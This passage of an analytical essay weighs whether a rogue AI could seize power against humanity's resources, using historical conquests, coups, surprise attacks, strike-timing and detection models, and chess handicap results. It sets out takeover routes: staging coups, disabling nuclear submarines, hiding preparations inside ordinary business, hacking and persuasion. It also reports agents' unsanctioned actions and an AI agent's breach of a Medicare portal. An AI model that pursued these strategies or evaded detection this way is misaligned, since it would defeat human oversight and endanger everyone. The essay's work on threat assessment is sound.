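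Kokotajlo accepts this and treats the alliances as part of the cunning. But the allies had their own reasons. The Tlaxcalans were old enemies of the Aztecs and saw themselves as using the Spanish to win a local war. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) gives most of the credit to disease, native disunity and steel weapons, and rejects the idea that the conquistadors were exceptional men. Restall also shows that Spaniards had already made a routine of seizing local rulers in the Caribbean. That supports Kokotajlo's claim that experience mattered, though it weakens the case that Cortés was a genius.

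Some historians give the technology more weight than Kokotajlo does. John Guilmartin, in a 1991 essay on the fall of the Incas, argued that horses and steel gave the Spanish an enormous advantage in open battle. On this view the technological gap was thousands of years, since the most useful equipment was ancient in Europe and unknown in Peru. If so, the conquests are evidence about an AI with vastly better weapons, not about one that is only somewhat better than its opponents.

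Some similar expeditions failed, although Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by saying that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there was no long list of failures to ignore. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and four of them came out alive. Hernando de Soto's expedition landed there in 1539 with more than 600 men, wandered for four years, lost about half of them and conquered nothing. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept most of their land until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo also says he found his third case, Albuquerque, by predicting that another such story must exist in the same period, which is a fair but very small test of his theory.

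Bad luck played a part in these failures, but Florida, the Maya country and southern Chile also had no single emperor whose capture would make millions of people obey. The Aztecs and Incas had already built systems for collecting tribute and giving orders, which the Spanish could take over from the top. The world today has about 200 governments, so it is more like the Maya country than Peru. It would become more like Peru if most of those governments relied on a single AI system.

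The conquests also took time. Two years passed between Cortés's landing and the fall of Tenochtitlán, and Spain needed four decades to end Inca resistance. In 1532 the Incas apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico eleven years earlier, so Pizarro could repeat Cortés's tactic. Today a government would hear about an attack on another government within hours.

Luck is harder to assess. Cortés could easily have died on the night he fled the capital, and Kokotajlo could not then have used him as an example. Several expeditions succeeded in the same few decades, so luck can't be the whole explanation. But nobody can estimate a probability from these cases, because there are only a handful of successes, the list of failures is incomplete, and the attackers benefited from a disease they hadn't planned. The cases do show that conquest is possible from a starting share of well under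 1 per cent.

### Coups

A military coup is a more recent way for a small group to gain control of a state's resources. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne listed 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week. Successful plotters typically command a small part of the army at the start and all of it by the end, and often hardly anyone fires a shot.

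Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains how this can happen. Singh argues that most officers in a coup care less about which side wins than about being on the winning side and avoiding a civil war within the army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". This is why they rush to the radio station, announce that the whole army is behind them, and try to keep any objection off the air.

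A simple model shows why the number of plotters can matter so little. Suppose an officer thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding. Ending up on the losing side would cost him *c*, and he dislikes the plotters enough that joining them costs him a further *b*. If he joins, he expects to lose (1 − *p*)*c* + *b*. If he resists, he expects to lose *pc*. So he joins when

*p* > ½ + *b* ÷ (2*c*).

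If being on the losing side is five times as bad as serving people he dislikes, an officer joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If every officer reasons like this and hears the same convincing broadcast, they all join, and the coup succeeds because they expected it to. They would all have resisted if the broadcast had been unconvincing.

Singh's data fit this account. Coup attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about two-fifths of the time, and those led by junior officers and ordinary soldiers between a quarter and a third of the time. Generals can call a meeting and present the coup as settled, while a sergeant has to take something by force before anyone will listen. The success rate for the lowest ranks is still remarkable given how little they control.

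Even senior officials can fail to take power if the broadcast goes wrong. The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. They gave a nervous press conference, and state television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Officers who might have obeyed could see that others weren't, and the coup collapsed within three days.

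These success rates cover only attempted coups. Plotters tend to wait until they think they have a good chance, and most attempts took place in poor countries with weak governments. The rates therefore don't imply that any small group has an even chance of taking over any country.

Coups are the clearest evidence that comparing resources can mislead. When tank crews defect, they take the government's tanks with them. The drones in the earlier example also changed sides, though without people defecting.

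### An opponent that isn't human

A rogue AI attempting a coup could imitate a general's voice or flood a headquarters with false reports, making it look as if the coup had already succeeded more easily than any sergeant could. But officers join a coup partly because they expect to remain officers under the new government. An AI that announced itself as the new ruler would have trouble persuading each officer that all the others were about to accept it. It would do better to act through an ambitious human, though that person might then be able to disobey it.

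Human allies raise a similar difficulty. The Tlaxcalans could see the Spanish as one more faction, with leaders who ate, married and bargained in familiar ways. Many people would refuse to help an AI against other humans if they knew they were doing so. Others would probably help it for money or, like the Tlaxcalans, to fight an enemy they hated, and some wouldn't know that an AI was paying them.

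One coup would also capture only one country, and nine have nuclear weapons. If an AI had to take over all nine, and each attempt had an independent one-in-two chance, its chance of success would be 1 in 512. But the attempts wouldn't be independent. The first might alert the other eight governments and lower the AI's odds. Or the same AI system might already be working in all nine command structures, so that a single defection could succeed or fail in all of them at once.

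That possibility has no good human precedent. Cortés had to win over tens of thousands of allies who could have refused, and a general plotting a coup has to worry about what every colonel is thinking. Copies of one AI, working in jobs that soldiers and officials used to do, might not have to persuade each other or guess each other's intentions. How much the record of human conflict understates a rogue AI's chances depends heavily on how many of those jobs people have already given to AI systems, and on whether the systems would act together. The record may overstate the chances of an AI that has none of those jobs, because every successful conqueror and plotter in it could at least pick up a weapon.

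## Whether a strike could come before humans mobilise

In the models of conflict, only the resources used in the fighting count, so an attacker that finished quickly enough could make most of humanity's lead in resources irrelevant. Strategists distinguish the forces in being, which a country can use at once, from its "war potential", which it could turn into forces later. In *War Potential of Nations*, the political economist Klaus Knorr (1956) used the second term for every element of military strength other than the armed forces themselves, and divided it into economic capacity, administrative competence and the motivation to fight.

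The encyclopaedia article *Military Power Potential* points out that potential adds to a country's strength only if there is time to mobilise it. Germany produced only a fifth as many combat munitions in 1939 as in 1944. The United States spent 2 per cent of its national income on the military in 1940, 11 per cent in 1941, 31 per cent in 1942 and 42 per cent in 1943, according to Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. So the world's largest economy took about three years to mobilise fully, even though the war had started before it began mobilising.

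Premise (2) is that humans could mobilise their resources in time. Their lead over a rogue AI is mostly potential, since few of the world's people, factories and computers are currently devoted to stopping one.

### Industry that arrives too late

Nuclear weapons raised the same question in the 1940s. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the atomic bomb's main effect would be to squeeze the violence of a war into a much shorter time. Ordinary bombs could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but a large air force needed months or years to do to a country what atomic bombs might do in days.

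A country that lost its cities in the first week couldn't use their factories or workers, and would have to fight "with the men already mobilized and with the equipment already in the arsenals". A lead in raw materials would hardly matter, just as a lead in gold had hardly mattered in the Second World War. Brodie noted that slow-acting advantages had failed before. France had a stronger navy than Prussia in 1870, and Britain and France together had a stronger one than Germany in 1940, but the French armies collapsed both times before sea power could make a difference.

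Brodie's answer was to guarantee retaliation. An attacker that expects to lose its own cities gains little by destroying the enemy's a few hours earlier, and a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. The retaliating force would need hidden, scattered bases, its own communications, and a commander authorised to act alone, because the supreme command might be dead.

Twelve years later, Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* against the common assumption that this problem had disappeared because both sides had the bomb. A country could own weapons and still be unable to use them after an attack. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving at about one in a million, even if each had its own base and a very strong shelter.

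Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force that is meant to strike second. It must:

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. get past the enemy's defences;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters.

A force can do well at every hurdle and still mostly fail. If 80 per cent of the weapons clear each of the last five hurdles, only about a third clear all five. Measures that help with one hurdle can also make another harder. Missile submarines, then still in development, would be hard to find and so likely to survive, but also hard to reach with an order.

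The same reasoning applies to a conflict with an AI. Guards, spare computers and engineers who can cut the power are useful only if they can still function after the AI's first move and someone can direct them.

### Three surprise attacks

In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank or damaged 19 ships at the American base at Pearl Harbor. *Fit to Fight* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 2014) reports that salvage crews returned ten of them to the fleet by the middle of 1942 and eventually raised and repaired all but three. The American aircraft carriers were away during the attack, and the Japanese spared the fuel tanks, the repair yard and the submarine base, according to the same organisation's *Pearl Harbor Attack*. A 1944 salvage report adds that the yard's power plant was intact and that people were back at work before the bombs stopped falling.

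Even a much more thorough attack on Pearl Harbor would have left American industry untouched. According to Harrison, the United States built 153,000 combat aircraft to Japan's 41,000 from 1942 to 1944, and more than fifteen times as many major warships.

The German invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 did far more damage. It achieved total strategic surprise, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*. Moscow issued its first order to counterattack several hours after sunrise, and by then the Germans held every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the Carpathians. Harrison (1992) reports in *Barbarossa* that about 1.75 million Soviet soldiers had died by the end of the year, compared with nearly 200,000 Germans.

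Germany was relying entirely on a quick victory, with small stocks of weapons and low production. Its planners believed the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had more than 5 million, according to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*. Soviet factories raised tank production from 300 a month in the first half of 1941 to 800 a month in the second half, and tripled their output of guns and mortars, while workers were dismantling munitions plants and moving them east by rail.

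The outcome was close because the invasion also destroyed or captured much of the Soviet Union's economic potential. Coal and electricity supplies fell by a third within six months, and steel by as much as half. Aircraft production dropped from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter to just over 1,000 in the fourth. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only about two-thirds the size of Germany's, though the two had been equal before the war.

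Harrison divides the Second World War into two periods. Until late 1941 or some time in 1942, surprise, speed and military skill brought Germany and Japan huge victories over richer opponents. Then the war became one of attrition, which the larger economies won. The output of the Allied great powers was double that of their opponents in 1941 and triple in 1944.

In the first period of the war, Germany, Japan and their allies took control of territory where nearly 350 million people had lived before it began. If those places had kept producing as they did in 1938, the two sides would have had roughly equal output, leaving out China. But they produced less under occupation. France's output, for example, fell by more than a quarter between 1941 and 1944. An AI might have the same trouble with captured factories that depend on human workers, but perhaps not with automated ones.

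In June 1967, by contrast, surprise was decisive. Israel sent all but twelve of its nearly 200 combat jets against Egypt (University of Michigan, *Operation Focus*). The pilots wrecked the runways first, then attacked the aircraft stranded on the ground, and the first wave destroyed 197 planes in two hours (IDF, *Operation Moked (1967)*). After 170 minutes, Egypt had lost 293 of its nearly 500 aircraft (The National Interest, *How Israel's Air Force Really Won the Six-Day War*).

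The Israelis attacked several airfields simultaneously, four to five hours after dawn, which apparently added to the surprise. According to the CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces*, they also counted on poor communications between the Arab states to give them time to finish with Egypt before turning to Syria and Jordan. Egypt had more than ten times Israel's population, but this made no difference in a war that lasted six days.

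Israel's aims were limited, however. It took the Sinai peninsula and did not try to govern Egypt. The Soviet Union soon supplied Egypt with new aircraft, and Egypt attacked Israel again in 1973.

### What a strike has to remove

Surprise was nearly complete in all three attacks, so it can't explain why they ended differently. The defenders' ability to replace their losses explains more of the difference.

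Suppose the defenders start with forces *F*, and the strike destroys a share *x* of them. After a delay of *m* months, the defenders' potential starts to add *P* units of force a month, but the strike has destroyed a share *y* of that potential too. Then *t* months after the strike, once the delay is over, they have

*F*(1 − *x*) + *P*(1 − *y*)(*t* − *m*).

Suppose the defenders start with 100 units and add 20 a month after a three-month delay, and the attacker is safe until they have 50. The table shows how long the attacker has to finish the war.

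| Share of forces destroyed | Share of potential destroyed | Time before the defenders have 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 5 months |
| 100% | none | 5.5 months |
| 90% | 50% | 7 months |
| 90% | 90% | 23 months |

Destroying the last tenth of the defenders' forces gains the attacker only two weeks, while destroying nine-tenths of their potential gains it a year and a half. A strike is therefore decisive only if it destroys the defenders' ability to respond as well as their existing forces. Israel could win in 1967 without destroying Egypt's potential because it needed only six days.

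However quickly an AI struck, the resources humanity had not yet mobilised would still matter, because a takeover has to last. The AI would have to destroy those resources, capture them, or keep people from ever using them.

*y* can be high even if every factory is still standing, because two of Knorr's three components are administrative competence and motivation. A government that can't give orders has lost the first, and one that surrenders has lost the second. When France gave up in 1940, it still had an empire with as many as two million soldiers or potential soldiers. It might be easier for an AI to cause confusion or despair than to destroy the world's industry, and the effect on the formula would be the same.

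### The timing test

People have to notice an attack, decide what to do about it, and get the response to where it's needed. A strike comes before the response only if

detection + decision + deployment > strike.

Humans can mobilise in time only if they can detect a strike, decide how to respond and act before it ends. Both the strike and the response are timed from the first sign that people could have noticed, and the strike ends when they can no longer respond. If a strike takes a week, people who need three days to detect it, two to decide and one to act will be in time, but they will be too late if they need five days to decide.

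Recent incidents give some idea of how long people can take to learn of an AI's unsanctioned actions. In July 2026, security staff took three days to notice such actions by agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, then contained them within about an hour. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. But the government couldn't begin to decide on a response until it learned of the breach, whether the delay was in discovering it or in reporting it.

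Decisions take longer when a mistake would do serious harm. Wohlstetter pointed out that a government can send bombers towards their targets and call them back, but it can't recall a missile, so it will wait for much clearer evidence before firing one. Switching off a country's data centres is only partly reversible. People can switch them on again, but hospitals and payment systems may have stopped in the meantime, and a minister who gave the order because of a false alarm would have to justify the disruption. Decisions can also take longer when several allies have to agree, because each can read the evidence differently.

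Deploying a response could take anywhere from an hour, if it only requires closing an account, to years, if it requires new factories. AI 2027 forecasts AI copies that think at 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy could do 50 hours of human thinking during a one-hour delay, and 50 years of it during a one-year delay.

| Human response | Time taken | Thinking time for each AI copy at 50 times human speed |
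|---|---|---|
| Contain the agents in the institute's tests, once noticed | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Notice them | 3 days | 5 months |
| Inform the Australian government | about 3 months | 12 years |
| Raise US military spending from 2% to 31% of income | 2 years | 100 years |

Agents in mid-2026 did not think nearly this fast. The 30 tokens a second in the Artificial Analysis benchmark is three or four times the speed of human thought. But by Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 would need one to nine hours at that speed to do an hour of a programmer's work. A group of agents could still be much faster on jobs they can divide among themselves.

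Thinking faster would speed up the planning of a strike but not its physical stages. Israeli pilots would have needed the same time to reach Egypt however well the attack was planned. An AI's speed would therefore help it most in attacks with short physical stages, such as attacks on computer networks, and least in attacks that required it to build an army.

People can also shorten the time they need to respond. An automatic cut-off removes the decision stage, and an office that has rehearsed a shutdown will deploy faster than one that hasn't. The drawback is more false alarms, which belong to the first of Wohlstetter's hurdles. After too many, people may start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

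### Weapons that work only in secret

A strike can also come before humans mobilise because nobody yet knows there is a threat. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after an opponent learns of them, from covert ones, which don't. Nuclear weapons are public, and their owner can often get its way by threatening to use them. A secret swarm of armed drones is covert, because a government that knew about it would seize it. pimpale expects covert capabilities to do more harm, since their owner has to use them to gain anything from them.

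A public lead gives opponents time to respond. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union spent those years building its own. Brodie was more worried about a concealed monopoly, in which countries agreed to give up the bomb but one secretly kept it. He called this one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. A rogue AI with a covert weapon would be in a similar position to the country that kept the bomb.

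Strategists call an attack on an opponent's forces "counterforce" and an attack on its leaders "decapitation". Either would be extremely difficult against the whole world. At least six of the nine nuclear-armed countries have submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Suppose 20 such submarines are at sea, and an AI has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each one before it can fire. If these chances are independent, the AI has a 36 per cent chance of disabling all 20. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance of disabling each one. A software flaw shared by many submarines would make the task easier.

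A decapitation strike, which aims to destroy a country's leadership, needs fewer targets. Brodie warned that a single bomb on Washington could throw American mobilisation into complete confusion, because the president, all the president's successors and the top commanders worked there. Governments have since prepared for such an attack. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

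A country can also mobilise for a while without its leader. Stalin lost his nerve within a week of the German invasion and withdrew to a country house until his colleagues came to propose a war cabinet. Harrison describes how the official planning system became irrelevant that summer, while individual leaders improvised the evacuation of factories and people lower down converted other factories to war production without waiting for orders from the Kremlin. This is encouraging, but those people could still telephone one another and trust that they were speaking to the right person, which might not be true in a conflict with an AI.

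Neither kind of attack would eliminate the general population. Even a weapon that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million, roughly the world's population in 1750. The survivors would be a serious problem for an AI that wanted control, but many would be too busy finding food and clean water to fight it.

Submarines and missiles may also be less useful against an AI than against a state. A force that strikes second deters an attack only if it can hurt the attacker in a way that matters, as pimpale notes. A rogue AI would have no cities, and its copies might run in data centres that people need. Brodie thought it inconceivable that the victim of an atomic attack wouldn't know who was responsible, because there were only two or three great powers and an attack would follow a long quarrel. An AI could attack without a quarrel, or make its attack look like another government's,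 so the submarines might fire at the wrong target.

Against an AI, a simpler kind of second-strike force would be more useful. It would include engineers who can disconnect a data centre by hand, radios that don't depend on the internet, clean computers in storage, and enough food and medicine to sustain people while they use this equipment. These are forces in being in Brodie's sense, because nobody could assemble them during the attack.

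### Hiding the preparations

The main objection to the idea of a sudden takeover is that it would take enormous preparation, and somebody would notice. Brodie made the same point about invading a great power after bombing it. The invaders would have to seize sites all over the country almost at once, and their preparations might be too large to keep secret. Israel used nearly its whole air force just to surprise one country that had a few hundred aircraft.

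Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, raise a similar problem for a government that hopes to use superintelligence to dominate its rivals. The technology would have to produce an extremely fast leap in military power and defeat nuclear retaliation. If the leap were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene. Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide.

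A small calculation shows how strong the objection can be. Suppose an AI's plan needs *n* separate steps, and each step has a chance *q* of exposing the AI in time for humans to shut it down. The chance that the AI stays hidden is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A bigger plan is more likely to work if nobody finds it, but less likely to stay hidden. The success rates in the second column are invented for illustration.

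| Steps in the plan | Chance it works if nobody finds it | Chance of success overall, *q* = 1% | Chance of success overall, *q* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 18% | 45% |
| 500 | 95% | 0.6% | 58% |

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the AI, the largest plan has almost no chance of success, and the AI does best with a smaller plan that would fail half the time even if nobody noticed it. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the largest plan is the best. The objection therefore depends on both the number of steps and how suspicious each one looks.

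The usual reply is that an AI's preparations for a strike could look like ordinary business. Companies order chips, rent warehouses, hire contractors and build robots every day. An AI working inside a superintelligence project would have to hide only what it meant to do with the computers and power supply, since everyone would already know about them. One of Katzke and Futerman's governments would have to hide the project itself. If people had given the AI control of drones or factories as part of its job, they would already have paid for most of the preparation.

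This reply has some historical support. Germany placed 153 divisions on the Soviet front in June 1941, far too many to hide, and Soviet intelligence had reported the build-up for months. Stalin was still surprised, because he had persuaded himself that Hitler wouldn't attack yet. Wohlstetter complained that Western analysts made a related mistake by assuming that a Soviet attack would come in the way that gave the most warning, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. He called these assumptions "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". Someone who expects a rogue AI to begin by building a secret army makes the same kind of assumption.

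But many people observe ordinary business. A warehouse has a landlord, neighbours, insurers and tax inspectors, and an accountant will eventually notice if a company keeps buying equipment it has no obvious use for. Some preparations also have no innocent explanation. A delivery drone needs changes before it can attack anyone, and the people who maintain it may notice them. An AI cannot rehearse the whole attack without revealing it, so it could misjudge its opponents as badly as the German planners misjudged the Red Army.

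These observers protect people only if they are independent of the AI. When the same system runs the warehouse, keeps its accounts and answers the inspector's questions, *q* falls for every step. It would stay higher if a person sometimes went to the warehouse and counted the drones.

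## Whether intelligence can make up for missing material resources

Even an undetected rogue AI needs a plan that works with the few machines it has. The models of conflict represent its entire skill advantage with one number, *e*, the number of human units that one AI unit is worth. People who expect a superintelligence to win think that *e* would be enormous, or that the AI would win in a way that counting units could not describe. Their critics think a war requires many things besides intelligence, most of which humans own.

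### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that intelligence can make up for missing resources in the chapter *We'd Lose* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A common objection is that an AI is stuck inside a computer. On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* replies that people get a lot done without using their own strength, and an AI could too. Companies might put it in charge of their robots, or it might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory.

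Yudkowsky and Soares can't say which route a superintelligence would take, but they don't think they need to, just as a spectator can expect Magnus Carlsen to win without foreseeing his moves. Yudkowsky made the same argument years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*. He doesn't play chess well enough to predict different moves for Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

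A commenter on a repost of the essay objected that coins have the same property, though they aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that about half of a thousand tosses will land heads. The comparison shows that people trust such forecasts because of past results. They have seen many coin tosses, and Kasparov has played many games.

Chess players sum up these records in Elo ratings. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

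1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700 and puts the human record at 2882. With that gap, Stockfish should score about 99 per cent against the best player in history. No AI has a rating for a war in which it begins with 1 per cent of the world's resources, so confidence that it would win has to be based on something other than ratings.

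The Stockfish essay also makes a point in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares. Stockfish beats people even though it doesn't understand every position better than they do. An AI could likewise win a war despite being worse than people at some parts of it.

### Chess with missing pieces

Ratings are based on games in which both players start with all their pieces. A better test of premise (4) is to take some away from the stronger side. In November 2020, the program Komodo started without two of its pawns and beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, now plays with much larger handicaps.

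The table uses results and estimates from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The table's second column counts material by the usual values (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), so a full army is worth 39. In slow games, each human has 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and in blitz about three minutes plus a second or two a move.

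| Missing from Leela's side | Leela's army as a share of the human's | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 92% | Slow | About even against a strong grandmaster (estimate) |
| Rook | 87% | Slow | 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses against club players and masters |
| Rook | 87% | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters in the world's top 50 |
| Queen, with the human missing a knight | 83% | Blitz | One elite grandmaster scored 20–14, and nobody else broke even |
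| Queen | 77% | Blitz | About even against a player close to international master (estimate) |

The slow games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money to make the humans try hard. That makes them better evidence than casual online games, which *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes as biased in Leela's favour. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once. It kept the positions so complicated that most opponents eventually overlooked something. The humans who won had to play almost perfectly, with at least 97 per cent accuracy as measured by Stockfish.

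The humans did much better when they had time to think. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these matches, estimated in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura would need an extra rook to be level with Leela at three minutes a game, but only an extra knight at ten. Kaufman values a rook at about one pawn more than a knight at the start of a game, so roughly tripling the time was worth about a pawn. People who have prepared their response to a conflict with an AI would gain in the same way.

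These results show that skill far beyond the human level can make up for a material deficit of about a quarter, but Christiano's AI starts with a deficit of 99 per cent. A chess program with only a king and a pawn would lose to any beginner who knew the rules well and had a full set of pieces.

But chess gives the stronger player few ways to exploit its skill. Both sides see the whole board, nobody can invent a new piece, and pieces can't be persuaded to change sides. Leela's opponents had also studied the game for years, whereas nobody has practice fighting a superintelligence. The matches are a good reason to doubt that intelligence can overcome any material disadvantage under fixed rules. They are much weaker evidence about a contest in which the AI can hide or gain control of its opponent's resources.

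### Humans and other animals

Another argument that intelligence can make up for missing resources is based on humanity's rise. People are weaker than many animals but control what happens to those animals because people are cleverer. By the same reasoning, something cleverer than people would control what happens to people.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks human success comes from shared knowledge and cooperation rather than individual intelligence. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an ordinary person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because other people made discoveries and passed them on, and because banks, shops and telephones let millions of people work together. Grace thinks an individual human-level mind without a society produces almost nothing: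 "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

A mind twice as clever as any human wouldn't have technology twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, working on it. Greater intelligence doesn't always let one species conquer another either, since elephants are much cleverer than gnats and have not conquered them.

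Grace concedes that much of this argument might not apply to AI, because an AI can read most of what humanity has written down and its copies may coordinate better than people do. The outcome then depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total. If together they are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably can't take over the world, but if they are as capable as a million human civilisations, they probably can.

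Even the escaped system described earlier, with its 10,000 stolen H100-equivalents, is a society by this standard. It could run about 150,000 digital workers, which by Grace's figure is one and a half times as many people as the Manhattan Project employed. But over 90 per cent of the project's cost went on building factories and producing the bomb's material. A rogue AI with 150,000 digital physicists could do the research, but it would still need the factories and the material.

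Grace also applies the argument to companies. Large corporations can do things that no individual can, they pursue goals that differ from most people's, and they try to gain power. If greater ability were enough to take over, they should have done so by now. The usual reply is that corporations consist of people, who can leave, object or go to the police. That reply is sound, but it implies that a takeover requires obedient workers as well as ability.

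### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but better knowledge and tools give them far more power. On this view, society can limit how much power an AI gets even if it can't limit how clever the AI becomes. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control, and expect controlling AI to take up a growing part of people's jobs.

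The distinction between intelligence and power is right, and premise (4) depends on it, because effective power decides a conflict. But the distinction doesn't show that power would stay with those who hold it now. Narayanan and Kapoor set superintelligence aside because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent, whereas their opponents think a superintelligence would be good at turning intelligence into power. Bostrom's list of abilities, as Cold Takes summarises it, includes four general ways to do that.

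| Route | What intelligence supplies | What the AI still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better technology | Designs that nobody else has | Experiments, materials and somebody to build the thing |
| Persuasion | Arguments, offers and lies that suit each listener | People who listen, and who keep helping afterwards |
| Earning money | Work or trades that somebody will pay for | A bank account, and sellers who deliver |
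| Taking over others' systems | Ways past the software's defences | A connection to the system, and nobody who cuts it in time |

Earning money would be a slower way to gain resources than it first appears. If each of the 150,000 digital workers earned $50,000 a year, the escaped system would have an income of $7.5 billion. That is as much as a large company earns, but less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of world output, and it would have to grow about 150-fold to reach 1 per cent. Customers currently pay far less for AI's work than for human labour. They spend $90 billion a year on all AI, and at that rate 0.05 per cent of the chips would bring in about $45 million a year. Grace adds that an AI working openly would probably earn nothing for itself, because its owners would collect the money.

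Persuasion can be a much faster way to gain resources, as the conquistadors showed by recruiting native allies. But an AI would have to keep its allies loyal or win before they changed their minds.

Taking over other people's systems needs the least material. Recent progress in mathematics is relevant here because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture fits a pattern that Grace described in 2022. If the best human can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, society as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first AI that can is only a little better than the best human, but it has surpassed all of humanity at that task.

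Looking for a flaw in software is like looking for a proof, in that an AI can try many ideas and quickly learn whether one works. An AI might therefore go from slightly worse than the best human experts to better than all of them in a short time. Unlike theorems, however, computers have owners who can repair them, disconnect them or replace their software. These owners can also use AI to find the flaws first.

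### Experiments, materials and chaos

Grace uses "headroom" to mean how much better than humans anything could be at a task. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because nobody can beat a careful player. Forks have little, because existing forks already do nearly everything a fork can do. Competitive tasks usually have more, since a small advantage over an opponent can be enough to win.

Some tasks are so hard that greater intelligence can improve performance only slightly. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, an AI that made its starting measurements a thousand times more precise could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings would cancel the improvement. More thought about the same measurements would gain less than that, because the added precision has to come from better instruments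 in more places, which are material resources.

The results of a long plan that depends on how millions of people react may also be hard to predict. However, adjusting to events is often easier than predicting them. A pilot can't predict every gust of wind, but lands safely by correcting for each one as it comes. An AI could do the same with its plan if it had ways to observe events and act on them, such as cameras, accounts or helpers, though each correction would give people another chance to notice the AI.

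Experiments set another limit. If a new technology takes *a* years of thinking and *b* years of experiments, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast and needs *k* times less experimental work, the total time is

*a* ÷ *s* + *b* ÷ *k*.

If a project takes people two years of thinking and eight years of experiments, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast would still need just over eight years instead of ten. To go much faster, the AI has to learn more from each experiment.

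*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured *k* for AI research. Models and 24 human experts were given eight open-ended research problems, each with 40 hours on one H100 chip. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In the example, *k* = 2.3 would shorten the project to about three and a half years.

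This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, which is more striking than its current level. If that continued for another year, *k* would be about 37, and the ten-year project would take three months. But the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing went into them, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found none that contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either, which weakens the evidence against AI's ability to produce new ideas.

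A more serious limit is that the tasks gave quick and clear feedback, and scoring typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Real projects often lack a clear score, and some, such as growing crops, are slow to show results however intelligent the planner is.

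An AI could skip an experiment if it could predict the result. In a separate test on 1,173 past experiments, the best models' predictions were about halfway between a naive guess (the same score as last time) and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they will be 90 per cent of the way there by late 2030. These were computer experiments, though, and an AI would have less to learn from in a field with less data.

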